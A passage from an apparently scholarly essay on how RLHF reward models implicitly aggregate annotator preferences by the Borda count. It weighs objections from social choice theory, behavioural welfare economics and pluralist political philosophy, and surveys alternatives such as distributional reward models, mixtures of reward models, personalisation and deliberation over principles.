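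The guarantee also depends on the choice of region. Suppose a developer measured the similarity of answers in the running example by length alone, with *y* again at 100 words, *z* at 200 and *x* at 205. Lengths between 150 and 202.5 words are closest to *z*. If the region covered answers of up to 300 words, *z* would have a weight of 17.5%, and *x* would outrank *y*. If it covered answers of up to 600 words, *z* would have a weight of only 8.75%, and *y* would outrank *x*. Both regions satisfy the theorem, and nothing in people's preferences favours one over the other.

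The result also depends on how similarity is measured. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" might be close together in an embedding, but a patient would not regard them as near-copies. The method can also give too much weight to unusual answers. An incoherent reply that resembles nothing else in the data might represent a large part of the region, so other answers' results against it would count heavily. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss removes the need to find duplicates but requires specifying when two answers count as close.

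### Whether the other answers carry information

A defender of Borda can reply, as Maskin does, that the way people rank other answers gives information about how strongly they prefer *x* to *y*. This is a good reason to take the position of *z* into account, but not to give it more weight each time *z* appears. Once a developer knows that the 45 people rank *z* between *x* and *y*, further comparisons with *z* or its paraphrases add no information about how strongly those people feel.

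How often an answer appears would be informative if the answers were a representative sample of some population. An answer's Borda score is its average percentile, and a percentile means little without a reference population. A child at the 90th percentile for height is tall for that age because the other children are a fair sample of the age group. If the sample consisted mostly of repeated measurements of one family, the percentile would mainly compare the child with that family. Defenders of the Borda score as evidence of welfare need to say which answers make up the population and why an answer's percentile in a person's ranking should track how much it matters to that person.

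### Whether any reference set can be justified

The most natural comparison is with the answers the current model would give. An answer's Borda score is then the chance that a random person would prefer it to what they would otherwise have received. That chance is useful for deciding whether to change a model, and it may help to justify Borda as a default. But the score doesn't measure how much anyone gains. If the current model usually gives terrible answers, a mediocre answer and an excellent one will both beat most of them and get similar scores. The score also changes whenever the developer updates the model, as the example with repeated rounds showed.

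Another possibility is to count each distinct answer once, however many ways there are to phrase it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) meet the same difficulty in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they defend a Borda rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, when the theories only rank the options. The theories take the place of voters. They identify two objections to the rule. Removing an option can change the choice among those that remain, and the result depends on how one divides up the options. For example, giving money to a charity might count as one option or as a hundred, one for each possible amount.

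In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill suggests solving the second problem with a measure over the space of possible options. Splitting an option into several parts would then divide its weight among them without raising the total. The weighted loss applies much the same idea to text. But the measure needs a basis, and there is no obvious fact about how much of the space of replies to a grieving person is practical advice and how much is sympathy.

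Nehring sets the weights using people's preferences. He regards the Borda count as one of many rules that average an option's majority margins over its rivals and differ only in how much weight they give each rival. Options that everyone considers worse than another could get no weight, and clones could share theirs. He also proposes weighting each option by the proportion of people who rank it first. In the running example, everyone prefers *x* to *z* and nobody ranks *z* first, so *z* gets no weight under either method, and *y* wins.

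Nehring's rule can choose *x* even when a majority prefers *y*. If 25 of the 45 people in the minority ranked the answers *z*, *x*, *y* instead, the weights would be 20% for *x*, 55% for *y* and 25% for *z*. *x* would then win with a score of 0.535 to 0.5225 for *y*, although 55 people still rank *y* first. Nehring doesn't claim that these weights are ideal. They prevent useless answers from affecting the result, but the share of people who rank *z* first isn't clearly related to how strongly others prefer *x* to *y*. Annotators who compare two answers at a time also don't reveal which of all possible answers they would rank first.

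For percentiles to match utilities, the reference set would have to be spread evenly over each person's range of utilities, from worst to best. A developer would already need to know those utilities to assemble such a set. In the running example, *x* has the higher average utility if the majority values it at more than about 0.18 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. In that case, giving *z* more than 10% of the weight would produce the right ranking; otherwise, giving it less would. But a developer who knew which case applied would not need the Borda count to choose between *x* and *y*.

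Some parts of a Borda ranking don't depend on the reference set. Nehring defines one option as ordinally dominating another if it wins a majority against the other and does better than the other against every third option. The dominating option then has the higher score whatever the weights are. In the running example, *y* dominates *z*, but neither *x* nor *y* dominates the other. A developer could check which pairs pass this test, and treat the order of the remaining pairs as a product of the sampling until there is better evidence.

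### Whether maximal lotteries escape the problem

A maximal lottery ignores how often each answer appears. In the running example, it selects *y* whether *z* makes up 1% of the pool or 99%. Adding an exact copy of an answer can split that answer's probability between the two copies, but it doesn't affect the other answers' chances. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) develops a version for uncertain majority margins, which is also robust to adding inferior variants, such as older checkpoints of a language model.

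Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can still change a maximal lottery, however close the approximation is. Suppose *y* always wins, and the developer adds a paraphrase that beats it by 51 to 49 and does equally well against the others. The lottery moves all its probability from *y* to the paraphrase. Users would hardly notice, because the two answers are almost the same. The change matters more when different answers tie. If *x* and *y* each win half of their comparisons, a lottery that always gives *y* is maximal. But if the developer adds a paraphrase of *x* that beats both of them by the smallest possible margin, the lottery must give that paraphrase every time.

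Voting rules that are independent of exact clones can still be affected by near-copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can all lose this independence when there are four or more candidates and even a tiny proportion of voters do not rank the two clones next to each other. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating competitions, however, removing one of two similar candidates was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being perfect clones, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. A rule that fails in the worst case may therefore still be much less sensitive to near-copies than the Borda count.

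The answer chosen by a maximal lottery can also depend on whether a third answer is available. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, the lottery gives *y* half of the time and *x* a third of the time. Without *z*, it would always give *x*, which beats *y*, although nobody would have changed their mind about those two. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) says that maximal lotteries satisfy both independence of clones and IIA, but IIA holds here for comparisons between two given lotteries, which depend only on the margins among the answers in them, and not for the final choice.

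## Objections from behavioural welfare economics

The same annotator can choose *y* over *x* in the morning and *x* over *y* in the evening. The theorem on hidden context also covers this case, so a reward model trained on her pooled choices ranks the answers by Borda score. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, and behavioural welfare economics studies how far they can still do this when a person's choices conflict. Several of its proposals count against the Borda score as a measure of welfare, even when there is no need to compare one person's welfare with another's.

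### The Bernheim–Rangel criterion

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) make the most cautious proposal in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They distinguish two reasons for trusting a person's choices: the choices reveal underlying aims that economists should care about, or the choices are themselves the standard. They adopt the latter view, which requires no theory of what lies behind the choices. One option is then better than another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the person sometimes chooses each, the criterion leaves the two unranked.

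Two choices conflict in this sense only if the options were the same and the frame differed. A frame is a circumstance of choice, such as the order of presentation or the default option, that changes what someone chooses but not what is on offer. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish frames from features of the options by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car. The moment at which the person would have chosen is part of the frame, because it changes when someone else decides.

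By this test, the order of two answers on an annotator's screen is a frame, because the eventual user sees only one answer. Hurry is harder to classify. An annotator's rush to meet a quota affects only her choice, but a user with two minutes before a meeting may be better off with a short answer. A developer who treated the user's hurry as a frame would find a conflict where there is none, since the model could give short answers to people in a hurry and long ones to everyone else. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which conditions count as frames.

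In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a welfare criterion that never ranks an available option above the one a person chose. They prove that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked. Any method that ranks more pairs, as the Borda count usually does, must therefore sometimes imply that a person should have chosen differently.

The criterion also never produces a cycle, provided it draws on choices from every finite set of options. With choices from pairs alone, it can. If someone always picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, the criterion ranks each option below another. If the same person picks *a* when all three are available, the criterion no longer ranks *a* against *c*, and the cycle disappears. Annotators usually see only pairs, so a developer using the criterion would have to show them some larger sets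 as well.

### One annotator in two frames

Suppose we replace the 100 people in the running example with 100 working sessions of one annotator. Answer *y* is thorough, *x* is short, and *z* is a clumsier edit of *x*. In 55 sessions she has plenty of time and ranks the answers *y*, *x*, *z*. In the other 45 she rushes to meet a quota and ranks them *x*, *z*, *y*. She makes all three comparisons in every session, which gives 300 choices.

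She always chooses *x* over *z*, so *x* is better than *z* by the Bernheim–Rangel criterion. The criterion does not rank *y* against *x* or *z*, because her choice between *y* and each of them varies.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead look for the complete ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each choice, their swaps index counts the available options that a proposed ranking places above the chosen one. The best ranking has the lowest total. When every choice is between two options, each choice that contradicts the ranking adds 1 to the total, so the best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest choices. On such data the method is Kemeny's rule, which Risse defends for elections, applied to one person.

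| Method | Result | Choices contradicted, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim–Rangel | *x* above *z*, nothing else | 0 |
| Swaps index | *y*, *x*, *z* | 90 |
| Borda | *x*, *y*, *z* | 100 |

Both complete rankings contradict the 45 choices of *z* over *y*. The swaps ranking also contradicts the 45 choices of *x* over *y*, whereas the Borda ranking contradicts the 55 choices of *y* over *x*.

A defender of Borda could answer that strength of preference also matters within one person's life. If the thorough answer is slightly better when the annotator has time and almost useless when she doesn't, *x* may serve her better overall. This reply avoids comparing different people's feelings, though it still compares one person's feelings in different states. But Borda again infers a strong preference from the position of *z*, which is weak evidence when *z* is only a clumsier edit of *x*.

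### When Borda contradicts a choice that never varies

If the annotator's choices are transitive within each frame, and each pair of answers appears in the same mix of frames, the Borda count never contradicts the Bernheim–Rangel criterion. This holds for the same reason that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences among people, with frames in place of people.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person's choices within each frame maximise a consistent utility function, and every set of options can arise in every frame, then one option is better than another by their criterion exactly when it has higher utility in every frame. Frames therefore play the same role in their criterion as people do when economists ask whether a change benefits everyone.

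If an annotator's choices are not transitive, Borda can reverse a comparison that she always makes the same way. Suppose she always chooses *x* over *y*, and always chooses *y* over two other answers, *v* and *w*. She chooses *x* over *v* only 40% of the time, and likewise *x* over *w*, and she splits evenly between *v* and *w*. The table adds up each answer's pairwise shares.

| Answer | Against *x* | Against *y* | Against *v* | Against *w* | Total |
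|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| *y* | 0.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| *v* | 0.6 | 0.0 | – | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| *w* | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | – | 1.1 |

Borda ranks *y* first, although the annotator has never chosen it over *x*. On these choices, the Bernheim–Rangel criterion ranks *x* above *y*, and *y* above both *v* and *w*, so *x* is the only answer with nothing ranked above it. If she makes every comparison in every frame, her choices form a cycle in any frame where she picks *v* over *x*, because she also picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *v* there.

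A careless schedule of comparisons can produce the same shares from an annotator whose preferences are transitive in each frame. Suppose she ranks *x* first, *y* second, and *v* and *w* last when she has time, but ranks *v* and *w* first, *x* third and *y* last when she is rushed. The developer compares *y* with *v* and *w* only in unhurried sessions, but makes 60% of the comparisons of *x* with *v* and *w* in rushed ones. She prefers *x* to *y* in both frames, yet *y* gets the higher Borda score because it was compared with *v* and *w* only when she ranked it above them. Assigning pairs to sessions at random would largely prevent this, but pooled data without a record of the frames doesn't show whether a developer did so.

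The swaps index ranks *x* first in this example, but it can contradict a choice that never varies. If *x* won only 20% of its comparisons with *v* and *w*, the index would rank *y* first and *x* last. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which some sets of options come up more often than others. Suppose that out of 100 choices, a person picks *x* over *y* 45 times, *y* over *z* 45 times and *z* over *x* 5 times, and picks *y* from all three 5 times. The person never picks *x* when *z* is available, but the swaps index ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z* because that order conflicts with only 10 choices. The Bernheim–Rangel criterion compares *x* with *z* using only the choices in which both were available, whereas the swaps index uses all 100.

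### Whether frequent choices are better choices

Borda scores average how often people choose each answer. Using them to measure one person's welfare assumes that what she chooses more often tends to be better for her. Bernheim and Rangel find two problems with a rule of following the more common choice.

One is that frequency can mean several things. An analyst could count the kinds of frame in which a person chooses an option, or how often the person meets each kind, and the counts may disagree. In training, how often each frame occurs may depend on the developer's schedule:

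| Share of unhurried sessions | Bernheim–Rangel | Swaps index | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | *x* above *z* | *x*, *z*, *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 55% | *x* above *z* | *y*, *x*, *z* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 70% | *x* above *z* | *y*, *x*, *z* | *y*, *x*, *z* |

The annotator would make the same choices in each frame whatever the schedule, and the answers themselves would not change. It is hard to believe that changing the quota could alter which answer is better for her.

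The other problem is that people may choose best in unusual conditions. If someone understands the options only when they are presented in a particular way, and they rarely are, the few choices made under that presentation are a better guide to the person's welfare than all the rest.

Apesteguia and Ballester give the best defence of frequency. They consider a person who has one true ranking but sometimes fails to follow it, and prove that the swaps index recovers this ranking if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one. The condition holds in several standard models of error. In one, random errors distort how good each option seems. In another, people occasionally overlook their best option, and in a third, controlling their choices takes effort.

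But this defence favours *y* in the running example. If a true ranking lies behind the annotator's choices and meets the condition, it must be *y*, *x*, *z*, because *y* wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other answers and *x* always beats *z*. She would then err in 45% of her comparisons involving *y* but never between *x* and *z*, probably because *x* and *z* are almost the same text, so she can see at once which is better, while *y* differs from both in ways that are hard to weigh. The random-error model allows for this, because the size of the errors can depend on which options are available.

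The unanimous choice of *x* over *z* would then show that the comparison was easy, not that the difference mattered much. The Borda count treats it as a large advantage for *x* and ranks the wrong answer first. But in the Bradley–Terry model, errors are equally large for every pair, and both methods recover the true ranking from enough data.

Both methods can also go wrong because they rely on how often people choose an option. Apesteguia and Ballester note that their condition may fail when people don't consider every option, since they may then rarely choose a good one. Lu (2023) extended the swaps index to consumers choosing from infinitely many possible purchases and found that a suitable version of the condition holds for some models and fails for others.

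Suppose the better of two medical answers has an important warning in its last paragraph. An annotator chooses that answer whenever she reads that far, which she does in only 30% of comparisons, and chooses the worse answer in the other 70%. Collecting more of her choices would only give a more precise estimate of those percentages.

### Giving mistakes full weight

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which a person misunderstood what was on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know traffic comes from the right. These choices are a poor guide to the visitors' welfare because the visitors weren't attending to the traffic.

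Excluding a choice requires evidence other than the choices themselves, and an analyst's disapproval is not enough. The person might say that she overlooked something, or a simple test might show that she didn't know an important fact. Bernheim and Rangel also accept evidence from neuroscience, and think that the complexity of a decision could be relevant.

Asking the annotator which of her choices to trust would not settle the matter either. Her answer would be another choice made in a particular frame, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason based on choice alone to give it priority. If she also gave a conflicting answer, she would have to choose between the two, and so on indefinitely.

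In the running example, a developer might find from logs of the annotator's reading that she never reached the second half of *y* when she was rushed. If the developer dropped the 45 rushed sessions, all three methods would rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z*. The developer might instead find that she read everything, but that *y* won the 55 unhurried sessions by citing impressive sources that do not exist. If those sessions were dropped, every method would rank the answers *x*, *z*, *y*. The evidence about mistakes matters more here than the choice of rule, and a reward model trained on all 100 sessions does not use that evidence.

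This objection applies more to unfiltered data than to Borda. A developer who has a record of the conditions in which annotators made their choices can remove the suspect ones and then train a reward model as usual.

Borda is also less sensitive than the Bernheim–Rangel criterion to undetected mistakes. Suppose the annotator's considered ranking is *y*, *x*, *z*, and she reports *x*, *z*, *y* only when she misreads *y*. The Borda count still gives the considered ranking if this happens in fewer than a third of sessions, and the swaps index does if it happens in fewer than half. Under the Bernheim–Rangel criterion, one misreading in 100 sessions leaves *y* unranked against both other answers.

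### Whether a ranking should have gaps

By the Bernheim–Rangel criterion, the annotator's choices settle only the comparison between *x* and *z*, because she always preferred *x*. A reward model also ranks the other two pairs, and its fitted scores don't show which preference she always held and which, like *y* over *x*, she held only in most sessions. A critic can therefore object that the method produces a complete ranking that her choices don't support.

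The swaps index also gives a complete ranking, but it measures how many choices that ranking contradicts, which here is 90 out of 300, or 30%. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more caution in drawing conclusions about a person's true welfare when this value is high. A developer can't get the same warning from how well a Bradley–Terry model fits, because the model fits an even split between two answers perfectly.

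A language model has to answer, and the usual training method needs a score for every answer, but choosing an answer doesn't require claiming that it is better than every alternative. The Bernheim–Rangel criterion rules out *z* and leaves *x* and *y*. A developer could pick either because it is cheaper or easier to check, and could also use Borda scores as a practical way to choose. When choices are transitive within each frame and the mix of frames is even, the criterion never rules out the Borda winner. This helps justify Borda as a default, but not as a measure of welfare.

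A more damaging reply is that the criterion may rank almost nothing. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it can be extremely coarse when choices conflict severely. Ordinary noise is enough to cause this. If an answer wins 88% of its comparisons with another, its chance of winning ten in a row is about 28%, and its chance of winning fifty in a row is about 0.2%. Once the criterion ranks two answers, further choices between them can only remove that ranking, so the criterion tends to become less informative as a developer collects more data.

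Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as departures from consistent choice become small. But their result covers only people who always choose something close to their best option, not someone who usually chooses the best and occasionally chooses something much worse.

The problem grows with the number of people. Bernheim and Rangel extend their criterion to groups by counting one option as a clear improvement on another only if it is better for every member by that criterion. If one annotator among 100 once clicked on *z* instead of *x*, *x* would no longer count as a clear improvement on *z* for the group. A developer could relax the rule by ignoring choices that people make less than 5% of the time. But that would again treat rare choices as poor evidence, which Bernheim and Rangel warn against.

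### Green and Hojman's multiple selves

Another approach seems to give Borda a place in the theory of individual welfare. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman (2007) explain a person's choices as a compromise, reached by a scoring rule such as Borda, among conflicting preferences she holds at the same time. If a person's mind combines motives this way, combining her choices the same way might look natural.

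The scoring rule in Green and Hojman's theory describes how a person's motives produce choices, not how well off the person is. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) gives the example of a person who always chooses *x* over *y*. Green and Hojman would infer that most of the person's motives favour *x*. They would not conclude that *x* is better for the person, because the outvoted motives might be more intense or more closely related to well-being. They would conclude only that the motives might all favour *x* and can't all favour *y*.

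Green and Hojman work out which sets of preferences could explain a person's choices, and use them to calculate bounds on how much a change helps or harms that person. According to Apesteguia and Ballester, a later version of the theory gives the same incomplete welfare ranking as Bernheim and Rangel's.

Even if an annotator settled her inner conflicts by the Borda count, that would not support applying it to her pairwise choices. Suppose motives with 55% of the weight rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z*, and motives with 45% rank them *x*, *z*, *y*. When she sees all three answers, she picks *x*. When she sees only two, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so she always picks *y* over *x*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z*. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks *y* first, even though she would pick *x* from the full set, because its Borda scores come from her choices and not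 from her motives.

Her choices couldn't confirm that she uses Borda either. *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) proves that almost any monotonic rule can produce every possible pattern of choices, given a suitable mix of preferences. A rule is monotonic if a chosen option stays chosen when it rises in some of the person's preferences and nothing else changes.

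Borda is one of the exceptions in this family because it never ranks a Condorcet loser first. Someone who used it would never choose from three options the one she rejects when it is paired with each of the others. Choosing that option would show that she doesn't use Borda, but almost every other rule in the family can explain any pattern of choices that Borda can.

### Whether welfare needs a model of choice

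In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue that a policymaker who observes inconsistent choices should start from a model of how people choose, rather than work from the choices alone. This approach is appealing in the medical example, where a developer who knows that the annotator often stops reading early can infer that the answer with the warning is better, even though she usually rejects it.

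A model of how people choose can also give grounds for discounting a choice that never varies. Bernheim describes a theory by Manzini and Mariotti in which a person first eliminates whole categories of options for psychological reasons, then chooses what she prefers from the rest. Suppose an annotator rejects any answer with bullet points before she considers usefulness, so she always chooses a plain answer over a more useful bulleted one. The plain answer is better by the Bernheim–Rangel criterion and has a higher Borda score, but under the two-step model she may actually prefer the bulleted one.

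Bernheim objects that someone could equally call her dislike of bullet points a preference, which would fit the same choices but reverse the conclusion about her welfare. He finds the same difficulty in models of people who give extra weight to the present. Such people may be irrationally drawn to immediate rewards or irrationally anxious about distant ones, or they may behave as if a patient planner and an impatient doer were bargaining inside them. All these models can predict the same choices but have different implications for what would make the person better off, so testing a model against choices can't establish that its account of welfare is correct. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience may identify the mechanisms, but Bernheim doubts that it can show which of them count as preferences.

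Economists build such models despite his doubts. Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and what leads them to choose unwisely.

A developer who treats reward scores as welfare already relies on a model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which attributes every inconsistency in an annotator's choices to random error. If the model were accurate, the answer with the higher score would be the one she really prefers. In the running example it is inaccurate, because no set of scores fits her choices. Training still produces scores, but the model no longer gives the developer a reason to treat them as her welfare.

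At least two other accounts fit her choices. She may have one true ranking and make larger errors when the answers are less alike, in which case *y* is best. Or her needs may really differ when she is rushed, and *y* may be slightly better for her at some times and much worse at others, in which case *x* could be the best single answer. A developer could ask her to reconsider some of her hurried choices without a deadline. If she reversed them, that would not settle the question, because she would be choosing in a different frame, but if she found that she had misread *y*, that would be a reason to discard the original choices.

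## Whether a rule that nobody chose should be accepted

If the Borda count could be defended against every objection so far, the 55 people in the running example who wanted *y* could still ask why a language model gives them *x*. A developer who trained a reward model in the usual way could only answer that the reward model's prediction error is smallest when *x* scores highest. Pluralists, who hold that reasonable people can have conflicting values, think this answer is inadequate even if Borda is a good rule.

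### The argument from deliberate choice

Their argument has four premises:

1. Fitting one reward to conflicting judgements settles conflicts between people's values.
2. Reasonable people disagree about how to settle those conflicts.
3. Anyone who imposes a settlement on others owes them a justification that they could examine.
4. A rule that arises as a by-product of a loss function has no such justification.

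If all this is true, the people affected can reasonably refuse to accept the reward model's ranking as settling their disagreement. It doesn't follow that Borda is the wrong rule. The same argument would apply if the usual loss function had happened to produce maximal lotteries, and it would not apply to a developer who had chosen Borda and published the reasons.

The demand for a justification is plausible only when something important is at stake, so a model's style of humour doesn't need one. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) consider AI systems that distribute the burdens and benefits of living together in finer detail than public institutions can. They think it would be hard to justify doing without such systems if everyone affected had good reason to accept the results. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morality,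 RLHF, crowdsourcing and training on written principles all fail to supply that reason.

Someone might also deny that annotators' disagreements are conflicts of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually ask annotators which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive. If annotators differ only because some of them misjudge how helpful a response is, the reward model just averages out their errors.

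But annotators also have to decide what "helpful" means, and whether it matters more than avoiding harm when the two conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares them to judges, who apply abstract principles to particular cases, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. The paper develops measures of this discretion and applies them to HH-RLHF and another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, to show how annotators implicitly prioritise the principles. Annotators therefore make some of the trade-offs between principles before a loss function combines their labels, and replacing Borda would not change those choices.

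### What the critics want instead

Writers who share the complaint disagree about the remedy. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call the aggregation in ordinary reward modelling "rather intransparent or flawed", but do not object to aggregation itself. They want developers to choose the aggregation rule and apply it as a separate step.

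In one version of Conitzer and colleagues' proposal, several annotators form a jury for each prompt, and each juror ranks the same responses. The developer chooses a social welfare function, which could be the Borda count, to combine the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another version, a model predicts how each person in a representative sample would rate a response, and the function combines the predicted ratings. Conitzer and colleagues expect such methods to be fairer and generally more accurate, and to make people more willing to accept the system.

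Halpern and colleagues mainly worry that a single reward hides how it resolves conflicts. They use social choice theory to expose each procedure's assumptions so that developers can compare them. They describe the broader task as finding fair principles for incorporating the values people actually hold.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, come closest to the premise about justification, though their targets are different. They criticise the proposals that AI should follow human intentions, or should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both proposals give too little guidance and rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In their view, AI should instead follow principles that come from a fair process. Someone could accept all this and still regard the choice of voting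 rule as a technical detail, so applying their argument to Borda also requires showing that the rule decides matters on which people are owed a justification.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal of alignment. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Their view still allows Borda as a tool, because they distinguish a decision procedure from the standard that makes a decision right. A developer should use whichever procedure best serves the agreed standard, given the information available.

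In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Counting users equally may estimate their immediate welfare well, but it is a poor way to decide whether the model should produce the stories, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could select the annotators whom the harm would affect most, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A developer could explain to users why these procedures depart from Borda.

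### An unchosen trade-off

In the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the three reward models on jailbreak prompts and also measured how often each one picked the response that annotators had judged more helpful.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
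| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels recognises helpful responses no better than chance, so a developer would want some compromise. Compared with the model trained only on helpfulness labels, the combined model is 4.4 percentage points less accurate and prefers the harmful response about half as often. A developer might have found this trade-off reasonable, but nobody chose it. The 25.1% came from pooling two equal sets of labels, and a different mix would presumably have produced a different figure even if nobody had changed their mind about how much harm a helpful answer can excuse.

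Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the result to Borda, since harmful responses to jailbreak prompts also tend to be more helpful than refusals. The experiment can't separate this from other causes, such as how well the models generalise from ordinary conversations to jailbreak prompts. It also tests reward models rather than a finished chatbot. It therefore gives stronger evidence that pooling can settle a conflict without anyone noticing than it does that Borda settles conflicts badly.

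The simplest remedy would be to train one model for each objective and choose openly how to combine them. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, this requires a record of which objective each annotator followed. No such record exists when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

Their distributional method is meant for such cases. It gives each response a distribution of scores, which is either a bell curve with its own mean and spread or a set of probabilities over a fixed list of values. The method predicts a comparison by calculating how likely a random draw from one response's distribution is to exceed a random draw from the other's. Training adjusts the distributions to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, so a response that some annotators like and others condemn can get a wide distribution.

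The ranges can reveal a conflict that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the total variation in utility that came from differences between the responses' averages, rather than from the spread around each average. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together.

To use this information, they ranked responses by the first percentile of each range, which is close to the worst case. This reduced the bell-curve version's preference for harmful responses from 30.5% to 20.3%, but also lowered its accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points. The version with a fixed list of values, whose results appeared earlier, did better. Someone still has to choose the percentile, which determines how much an objection counts, but the choice is explicit, so a developer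 can publish it and critics can dispute it.

Halpern and colleagues describe several lines of later work. Some researchers keep a single reward but limit how strongly they optimise the language model for it, because strong optimisation can concentrate the model's output on a few high-scoring answers and amplify majority views. Others represent disagreement inside the reward model, as the distributional method does. A growing number of proposals drop the single ranking.

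### Several reward models

A 2025 paper that shares four authors with the survey by Halpern and colleagues proposes fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. In the running example, one model with 55% of the weight would rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z*, and another with 45% would rank them *x*, *z*, *y*. Together they reproduce all three pairwise shares exactly, which no single set of scores can do. No other mixture of complete rankings fits, so here the method would recover the two groups from anonymous data.

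A method that infers groups of users from pairwise comparisons can't always recover the real groups. Suppose half of the people rank the answers *x*, *y*, *z* and the other half rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. Every comparison then splits evenly. An equal mixture of the rankings *y*, *x*, *z* and *z*, *x*, *y* produces the same even splits, so the method might infer those two groups instead. A system built on them would treat *y* as the favourite of half its users, although it is nobody's favourite.

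Developers must also decide how a system with several reward models should respond. They could show users several answers, look for a consensus statement, or use the model that best fits a user's stated preferences. They could also pick a model at random for each response, with probability proportional to its weight. Halpern and colleagues think this last method is useful in creative work because it keeps a system from repeating the same few answers.

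In the running example, a random pick would give users *y* 55% of the time and *x* 45%. The average utility would lie between that of always giving *y* and always giving *x*, so it could never exceed the better of the two. The minority would still get its least favourite answer more than half the time. Showing both answers avoids this, but it gives users more to read and doesn't help when a system has to act.

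Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for different groups. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might conflict. A national government may also need one system for all its citizens.

### Personalisation

Personalisation applies the same idea to individuals. A developer rarely has enough data to train a separate reward model for each user, so researchers describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared components of reward, and estimate these from a handful of the user's choices. If this worked perfectly in the running example, everyone would get their favourite answer.

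Halpern and colleagues warn that it could also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and cite calls for limits. Such limits can't come only from the user's preferences, so a developer would again have to settle a conflict of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences may have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that a system that serves people's current preferences may end up manipulating them.

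Personalisation also cannot resolve a conflict between a user and everyone else. Someone who sends a jailbreak prompt wants the harmful response, so a system that learned this preference accurately would be more dangerous.

### Public deliberation over principles

People could instead agree on principles before anyone compares answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover which principles are true.

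Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles that give priority to the worst-off, and to endorse the choice afterwards. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

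A principle of this kind could favour or oppose the Borda winner. In the running example, a developer who had only the rankings and tried to spare people their worst outcome would choose *x*, because nobody ranks it last. In the Pell Grant example, priority for the worst-off favours the answer that mentions the grant, although that answer has the lower Borda score.

Agreed principles still leave many cases open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of preference labels. Someone then has to interpret them, which brings back the discretion that worries Buyl and colleagues. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters, but that requires another aggregation rule.

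Deliberation is also slow, so developers may be tempted to skip it. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, said they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes (quoted in Conitzer et al.).

### Whether some unchosen rule is inevitable

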